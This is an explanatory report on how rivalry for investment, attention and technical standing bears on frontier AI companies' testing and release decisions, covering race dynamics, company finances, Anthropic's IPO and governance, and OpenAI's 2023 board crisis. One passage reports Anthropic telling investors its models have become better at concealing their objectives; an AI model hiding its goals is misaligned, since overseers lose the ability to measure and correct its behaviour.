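# How competition for investors, attention and technical standing affects safety decisions at AI companies

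## What are AI companies competing for?

Frontier companies are the firms that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day, or models close to them. Most say they want to build general AI, a system that matches or surpasses people at most or all intellectual tasks. They compete for users, staff, investors' money, and recognition that their way of building it is the right one. They also decide how carefully to test their models and when to release them, and for about a decade researchers and company founders have worried that rivalry makes those decisions worse.

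### The companies and how they began

OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, also trains frontier models, as does SpaceXAI, which was formed when Elon Musk's AI company xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX. Leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

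Observers disagree about how many of these companies are in contention. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four rulers, four fates"), a Chinese overview from August 2026, named four American giants: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Three months later Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, described the frontier as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic alone. His main evidence was that their best public models had tied on an index of model capability from the research group Epoch AI, and that investors valued the two companies about equally.

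Several AI companies were founded amid rivalry. Google bought DeepMind, then four years old, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Tom's Hardware quotes that email and one from 2016 in which Musk feared that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual term for general AI.) Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Musk testified in court in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at that time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

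OpenAI's founders treated release as a safety decision from the start. Weeks before OpenAI was announced, Altman proposed bylaws, in an email OpenAI later published, that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". But the founders also needed a great deal of money, and Musk and Altman agreed on this even as opponents in court, according to O'Brien's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. The jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of the founding is right. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) interpreted the evidence as showing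 that OpenAI's leaders were caught up in power struggles early on.

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually joined him at Anthropic. In an interview that Contrary Research quotes, he says the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run them), but that compute alone would not give a model its values, so safety needed work of its own. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* says the founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, particularly how fast to release its most capable models. The two accounts are compatible, though Amodei is describing his own motives. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who worried about how others would build AI, and each added a competitor to the field.

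Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies had competed mostly for researchers and research results. After that they also competed for a mass market, and other technology firms soon released their own chatbots.

### General AI and the value of being first

There is no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies are competing to build. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and measures it from 0% to 100% with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects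 all these definitions, arguing partly that human thinking is not very general and partly that a definition should be measurable. One company could therefore announce that it had built AGI while a rival, using another definition, denied it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers then at OpenAI, gives the ordinary commercial reasons for wanting to be first. A leading company can keep its methods secret or patent them, and its customers find it troublesome to switch. It also gets early access to scarce resources such as hardware, data and research talent.

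Recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor without human help, may give AI companies a reason to compete that is specific to their field. If it happens, a small lead might grow into a very large one. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports growing belief that the companies are close to it. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, in large part because AI sped up the company's own development work. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this kind of self-improvement.

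AI companies also compete for power. Musk's talk of dictatorship was an early version of the worry that the winner could have too much of it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) expresses a milder version, contrasting a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with one in which many people share that power. If the winner may end up with that much control, even a company with no wish to dominate has a motive to stop others from winning.

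Being first may still not be worth what the companies are spending on it. Latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its research without paying for it, and Askell and colleagues concede that in many markets those advantages outweigh the leader's. Anthropic complained of something like this in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its models' abilities by collecting the models' answers on a huge scale. Askell and colleagues also allow for a perpetual race, in which companies simply try to stay ahead. They argue that the pressure to hurry would remain, especially where the gap between companies is small, as it is on Parekh's scoreboard.

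### Attention, investment and technical standing

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) writes "It's a race" and lists possible goals: artificial general intelligence (AGI), self-improvement, talent, the best models, or just the best test scores. Apart from AGI, the companies compete from month to month mostly for investors, attention and technical standing.

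Attention means users, press coverage and interest from potential employees. Investment pays for compute and salaries. Axios reported, while Anthropic was still a private company, that training a frontier-sized model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the building behind it costs far more. The companies also compete over the order in which they sell shares. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts thought listing first could be decisive, since investors might not want two giant AI offerings at once. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) advised readers not to make much of the order, because Wall Street already knew both companies well. Anthropic listed first, in November 2026.

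Technical standing is harder to see from outside. It means being recognised as the company with the right method for building general AI, and a company can have it without the most popular product. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI executive, raised more than $1 billion for his start-up Safe Superintelligence largely on his reputation. A company can also seek standing through its choice of how to measure progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an internal measure of how well the company's underlying models predict text, and argued that it gauges their intelligence better than the usual benchmarks. He also cautioned that each company measures this on its own data, so the results can't be compared cleanly between companies, as Parekh explains.

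Each prize helps a company win the others. A strong result gets a company noticed, which attracts customers, recruits and then investors. The company spends the investors' money on compute, and more compute and better staff improve its chances of another strong result. In 2026 this cycle first helped Anthropic and then hurt it. Its revenue for the first half of the year was over 14 times that of a year earlier, according to its prospectus, as cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in practical use, though he also mentions customers' trouble with its data retention terms and a possible seasonal dip. By late November its best model had tied with OpenAI's, and it had just raised money in the largest public offering on record,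 with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments to meet.

Founders understood early that the amount of money they announced would also signal whether their company could compete. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to launch OpenAI with $100 million. In an email that Fortune (2024) quotes, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". By OpenAI's account, Musk ended up giving the non-profit under $45 million, and other donors gave it over $90 million.

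### What safety costs, and which decisions are at stake

Safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm, needs the same skilled people and chips as research that makes them more capable. A company that spends another month testing a finished model for dangerous abilities also gives its rivals another month to work on theirs. Askell and colleagues add that safety limits can make a product perform less well, and that a company loses revenue on systems it decides it should not build. They base this on economic reasoning and do not measure it. They grant that safety work may speed up development somewhat; their argument requires only that the same money would have sped it up more if spent elsewhere.

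Rivalry can bear on at least five decisions:

- how long to test a model before release, and how many staff and how much compute to give the testers;
- when to release it, and whether to hold it back if the tests find something alarming;
- how much to disclose, chiefly in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests;
- what to promise in a safety policy (a company's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and acting on what it finds), and whether to keep the promise whatever rivals do;
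- how fast to train the next, more capable model.

Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that speed and safety can conflict. It said that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures to match (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have to list their risks before they sell shares, and their lawyers have good reason to include as many as possible. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic does when speed and safety conflict, though it is good evidence that the company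 sees the problem.

### Race to the bottom and the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies have equally good models almost ready, and each would like to spend two more months testing. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and takes customers and publicity from the other. The other company expects this and skips the tests too. Neither gains an advantage, just as if both had tested, but the public now has two poorly tested models. In a race to the bottom like this, each company cuts safety because its rivals might, until all of them are less safe than they would choose to be. In the extreme case that Askell and colleagues describe, the companies cut so much that winning is barely worth it.

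Game theorists compare this kind of trap to the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. For the two AI companies to be in a strict prisoner's dilemma, each would have to be better off skipping the tests even if it knew its rival would test. Askell and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that companies cut safety because of what they expect the others to do. If a company cuts corners only because it expects its rival to, good evidence that the rival is testing properly could change its mind. In the strict dilemma, that evidence would not be enough, and something else would have to change the companies' incentives, such as a law or the prospect of dealing with the same rival repeatedly.

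Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually compete by cutting back on testing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures. That pressure is weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company or insurer can cover. Nolan reports that Anthropic gave its investors the same warning about insurance seven years later.

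In its charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter also said that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge itself, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. The promise applies when another project is close to building AGI first, but it leaves open what OpenAI should do when it and a rival are equally close.

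## How does dependence on investors bear on safety decisions?

A frontier company spends heavily on chips, data centres, researchers and training for months before it has a model to sell. Much of the money comes from investors, who expect a return. The model's earnings depend on how it compares with other companies' models, because customers can switch to a better one and a company has to cut the price of a model that has fallen behind. A rival's release can therefore end the model's most profitable period, and longer safety testing may shorten that period by delaying the model's own release.

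### What a month of testing costs

In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, argued that companies recover much of the cost of their models "in the few post-release months that they are broadly available". Then competitors catch up and margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which companies have to recover their costs. He seems to have been objecting to government limits on who may use the newest models. The argument also applies when a company decides alone to test a model for longer, but its rivals are then not held back as they would be by a limit on every company.

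In an example with invented figures, a company spends $5 billion to train a model that earns $1.2 billion a month until a rival releases a better one, planned for six months from now. The company can release its model now or test it for one more month, and the rival can keep its date or also wait a month.

| The company | The rival | Months of strong sales | Revenue | Revenue minus training cost |
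|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now | Keeps its date | 6 | $7.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Tests for another month | Keeps its date | 5 | $6.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Tests for another month | Also waits a month | 6 | $7.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Releases now | Waits a month | 7 | $8.4 billion | $3.4 billion |

If the rival keeps its date, the extra month costs the company $1.2 billion, more than half of what it would have made. If both wait, the company sells for the same six months but gets its money later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, carrying the $5 billion for another month costs about $42 million. But whatever the rival does, the company makes $1.2 billion more by releasing at once. Money alone does not make this a prisoner's dilemma, because two companies that both wait earn no more than two that both release. It becomes a strict prisoner's dilemma if each company values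 the safety it gains from the extra tests at more than the $42 million in interest but less than $1.2 billion. Both would then be better off if both tested, but each would still do better by releasing, so each would need another reason to keep an agreement to test.

The example exaggerates the cost. The company's previous model still earns money during the extra month, so the company loses only the difference between the two models' earnings. Testers can do some of their work during training. Not all customers leave as soon as a rival releases a better model. And if a company uses a finished model in its own research before selling it, a later release costs it revenue but doesn't slow its work on the next model.

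People disagree about how quickly real models pay for themselves. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model for four months, had a gross margin of about 30% (the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves users). After salaries, marketing and other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even on the model, and it probably did not earn back what it had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. Amodei is more optimistic because he treats each model as a separate business, so a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million is profitable. On this view, the company reports a loss only because it is already paying for the next model, which costs about ten times as much. Dubach objects in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that this return might never arrive if a freely available model performs as well six months later.

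The two calculations differ partly because Epoch AI counts the whole research budget for a period, while Amodei's example counts only training and uses round numbers. The return in both depends on how long the model stays ahead.

Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue still rose 47% in three months, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Falling behind slowed Anthropic's growth, but far less abruptly than in the invented example, perhaps because demand for AI was growing so fast that even a company with a weaker model could sell more.

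### What the companies have raised and what they owe

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November, the company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

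The shares have swung widely since. They closed up 17% on their first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below $83, and by December 4 they were about 45% above that price, according to two Fortune articles that month.

Anthropic's obligations are much larger than the sum it raised. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as stretching over two decades. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. Suppliers will expect to be paid even if Anthropic releases its next model late. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute rented at short notice, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more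 than comparable compute" under its long contracts. This spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic could still afford to test a model for another month. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. It could absorb the loss in the invented example many times over. The pressure is longer-term, because Anthropic has promised to buy so much compute that its revenue has to keep growing quickly for years, and its investors have paid a price that assumes it will.

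SpaceXAI is in a different position because it belongs to a company with a rocket and satellite business. It also earns money from a rival, Anthropic, which rents compute from it, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month (*Anthropic's S-1*, by the investor platform Augment). According to PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, the contract can be terminated at 90 days' notice. Google also sells compute to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it. An AI company can therefore depend on a competitor for some of its financing.

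OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. In September, when several AI leaders called for a slowdown, Sam Altman told Fortune that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI did not feel pressure to do so (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said that the company would list when the business was ready (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *OpenAI will not go public this year*). He emphasised safety, but commercial reasons may also have mattered. Postponing a share sale spares a company some scrutiny from the stock market but does not slow its research, and two months after the interview OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's.

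### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks. SpaceX's prospectus has 38 pages on risks out of more than 250. A chart that Mills published puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. The risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words, so very long risk sections are not unique to AI companies.

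Anthropic warned investors that capabilities might outrun its safety measures. A week later, it added that, based on internal estimates, it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy, which it defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, reaching that threshold would trigger extra safety rules.

Anthropic also told investors that if it cannot get enough compute, or uses it badly, it "may be unable to train models that remain competitive" with those of other companies. Moving too slowly could therefore damage its business, as could moving too fast.

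Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He suggests the prospectus plays these things down because Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Its founders did present the mission to investors, in a letter that describes Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization" founded in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

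In the opinion article *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote at length about the risks to shareholders and said little about those to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is mostly about the law, which requires a company to warn the people who buy its shares. A harm that falls entirely on outsiders and never costs the company anything has no obvious place in an IPO filing.

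### Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

In an ordinary American company, directors who give up profit to benefit the public risk a lawsuit from shareholders, particularly when the company is up for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run the company, they were bound to sell because he had offered so much more than their advisers thought it was worth (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

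A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom to weigh other interests against shareholders' returns. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This permits directors to delay a model at shareholders' expense but puts little legal pressure on them to do so. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders, not the people an unsafe model might harm, can sue to enforce this balance. Shareholders of a listed company must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. Courts will generally accept a decision that informed directors with no personal stake in it could reasonably have made.

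There are also few precedents. The eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are public benefit corporations already on the stock market, but both are tiny compared with Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their own.

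Anthropic has added two protections of its own, both of which work through special classes of shares.

- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust** elects and removes a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and its shares pay nothing.
- **The founders** hold a single share, through a company of their own, that carries 50.1% of the general vote. It also pays nothing.

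Stock market investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, even if they all vote together. The technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares in November have no votes, with minor exceptions. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those that let Zuckerberg keep control of Meta and a family keep control of the New York Times.

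Keeping investors from taking control does not guarantee caution, because the people in control may also want to go fast. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left. He considers the Trust good for governance in general but not designed for AI safety. One of its recent appointees is Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The founders' judgement is therefore the most important safeguard, and it will matter most when safety would require a large sacrifice.

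Investors without votes can still put pressure on a company by refusing to buy its next issue of shares or by selling the ones they have. A falling share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It also reduces the value of the shares AI companies use to pay their staff, whom rivals are always trying to recruit.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tested a structure of this kind in November 2023. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and left the non-profit's board in charge. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat or vote.

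On November 17 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Microsoft had almost no warning. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. Investors pressed for Altman's return. The crisis also put in doubt a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which many employees were about to sell some of their shares. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

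The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. Microsoft had no vote, but it had enough compute and cash to take in almost the whole staff, which made the employees' threat to leave believable. It is harder to say how much of the outcome was due to investors, because employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including money, loyalty and fear that the company would collapse, and the directors lost support by explaining so little. If the staff had accepted the decision, investors alone might not have been able to reverse it.

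There is only weak evidence that the episode was a clash between safety and profit, though many people remember it that way. Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, said that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full review. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the reason the board stopped trusting him, though there was still no dispute about whether to release a particular model. The crisis shows that a board can lose to its staff and a large investor acting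 together, but not what would happen if a board blocked a release and published alarming test results to explain why.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them.

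The change could not go ahead until the attorneys general of California and Delaware were satisfied, and they obtained a further protection. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee at the Foundation can also stop a release. On paper this is stricter than the balancing required of Anthropic's directors. But at the time of the change nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would largely be overseeing themselves. Neither condition would prevent staff from leaving together, as they threatened to do in 2023.

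### Why investors might want caution

Investors also lose money when a company has an accident. Anthropic told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm (Ortutay). Business customers also care about safety, because they can suffer the consequences if a model leaks data or breaks into another firm's systems. Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract them.

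An accident can lose shareholders enough money to justify the cost of more testing. Suppose the company in the invented example were worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading. An accident that cut its share price by a tenth would cost shareholders $175 billion, so an extra month of testing at $1.2 billion would pay for itself if it made such an accident 0.7 percentage points less likely. But shareholders would weigh the risk of falling behind in the same way. If a month's delay made the company more than 0.7 points more likely to lose its lead, and that also cut the share price by a tenth, they would do better if the company released. A high valuation therefore increases the possible losses from both an accident and falling behind, and what investors want depends on which loss they think is more likely.

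Investors also have reason to want less safety than the public does. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, while a disaster could harm other people far more. And because an accident at one AI company hurts the others too, some of the benefit of each company's caution goes to its rivals.

An investor who owns parts of several companies would bear more of those shared losses. The clearest example is Google, which competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Augment cites a report by Fortune that roughly half of Google's and Amazon's recent gains in AI profits came from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. When Anthropic takes a customer from Google, Google recovers a little of the loss as a shareholder, which in theory weakens its motive to rush. The effect is probably small, since Google keeps everything its own models earn but only a fraction of what Anthropic's earn.

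Capital can also pay for safety work. Safety researchers need compute, and a company without access to frontier models would struggle to study them. Anthropic says in its prospectus that frontier companies "must invest in safety and alignment" (alignment means making a model act as people intend). Fundraising and compute totals don't show how much of either goes to safety, so they are poor evidence that the extra money has made models safer.

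### What investors have asked for

Few investors have publicly asked a frontier company for more caution. The best-known exception is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In 2023 he signed an open letter that called on all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none did. Some Microsoft shareholders have asked for less drastic steps. In December 2023, a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation failed at the company's annual meeting, with about a fifth of the votes in favor.

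Investors have had more success when they asked for changes to corporate structure. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, on terms that could have halved the total if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors in a 2024 round had also won the right to ask for their money back if the restructuring did not happen. Investors wanted and received ordinary shares without a cap on returns. The terms gave OpenAI a deadline for rewriting the rules meant to put its mission ahead of investors, though they included nothing about testing or release dates.

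Investors have also tolerated at least one expensive refusal. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or avoid its products. Investors still gave it $65 billion three months after Trump's announcement, so they evidently did not insist that it take every available contract. However, Anthropic was growing very fast at the time, and the refusal restricted what one customer could do with its models but did not hold back its next model.

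Investors bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares even though the prospectus kept the founders in control and the Trust in place, leaving shareholders unable to outvote them. Axios had suggested in June that some investors might value the shares at a discount because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. PitchBook had treated founder control and the Trust's survival as open questions that would affect the price. The sale doesn't show whether investors would stay if Anthropic held back a finished model for months while OpenAI's was already on sale. No frontier company has yet put its shareholders in that position.

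## How does the dispute over the right way to build general AI sharpen the rivalry?

An investor who backs an AI company is also betting on a method of building general AI. Most of the money has gone to companies that train large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Some prominent researchers think this method will never produce general AI, and they have raised billions of dollars to try others. Argument alone won't settle which method works, so each company tries to persuade outsiders with an impressive result before a rival does.

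### Scaling language models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely mainly on scaled-up language models. Such a model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. Scaling means doing both steps with more compute, data and practice problems, which developers expect will keep improving the model.

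Investors have mostly backed this method. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60% of the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Fortune (2026) put total venture investment in the first quarter at $300 billion, of which $188 billion went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo.

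The method's best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on the neural networks behind today's AI. One of his arguments, from 2023, is that errors accumulate. If every token has a small, independent chance *e* of making an answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts.

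LeCun's formula does not describe the best systems of late 2026, because they can recover from errors. A model can notice a mistake and go back, and a group of agents can abandon an approach that isn't working. In September, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. They generated about 130 billion tokens along the way, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and a computer checked the finished proof in the programming language Lean.

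The proof is strong evidence that scaling still works on tasks where a computer can check the work. It is weaker evidence about tasks with no clear right answer, for which reinforcement learning lacks a reliable score. The agents also had help from human ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had departed from the methods most of their colleagues used.

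### World models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. OpenAI raised more than 100 times as much the same month. In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covered a conference where LeCun said he still considers large language models a dead end.

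AMI Labs is building world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. LeCun's design converts video into a compressed description and predicts the next description instead of every pixel, leaving out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The system would simulate the results of several possible actions and choose the one that best meets its goal.

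LeCun often supports this approach with a calculation about children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through sight. A large language model trains on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that sight teaches a child things about the world that text cannot. But most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, so counting bytes overstates how much the child can learn from it. Language model companies also now train their models on images.

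World models have not yet produced anything comparable to the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), researchers close to LeCun released papers in May 2026 that gave mathematical support for his training method but also found that current models are brittle. AMI Labs does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years, so not having one in 2026 is not much evidence against it.

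Other researchers have made the same move. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, 2026). Google DeepMind and Meta also work on world models, so they would have their own work to build on if LeCun turned out to be right.

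### Safe Superintelligence and other new companies

Ilya Sutskever did as much as anyone to establish that scaling works, first in image recognition and then at OpenAI. He now thinks its returns are diminishing. According to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* ("Nvidia spent $5 billion on Ilya Sutskever, father of GPT"), his main complaint is that language models generalise poorly, because they do very well on some tasks but fail when the setting changes. He has revealed very little about his alternative except that it draws on neglected aspects of how the human brain works, so outsiders have almost no evidence by which to judge it.

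Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with a plan to build safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then. The founders said this would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors accepted the plan, valuing SSI at about $30 billion in 2025 although it had no revenue. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) ("Ilya gets Jensen Huang's big bet") counted 33 people who listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn, which puts the valuation at about $900 million per person.

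In July 2026 Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in SSI. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), the deal should increase SSI's compute tenfold within 12 months. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup* (2026) reported that Nvidia had seen some of SSI's closely guarded research, which suggests that the work impressed at least one well-informed outsider. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, because SSI had mostly used Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's.

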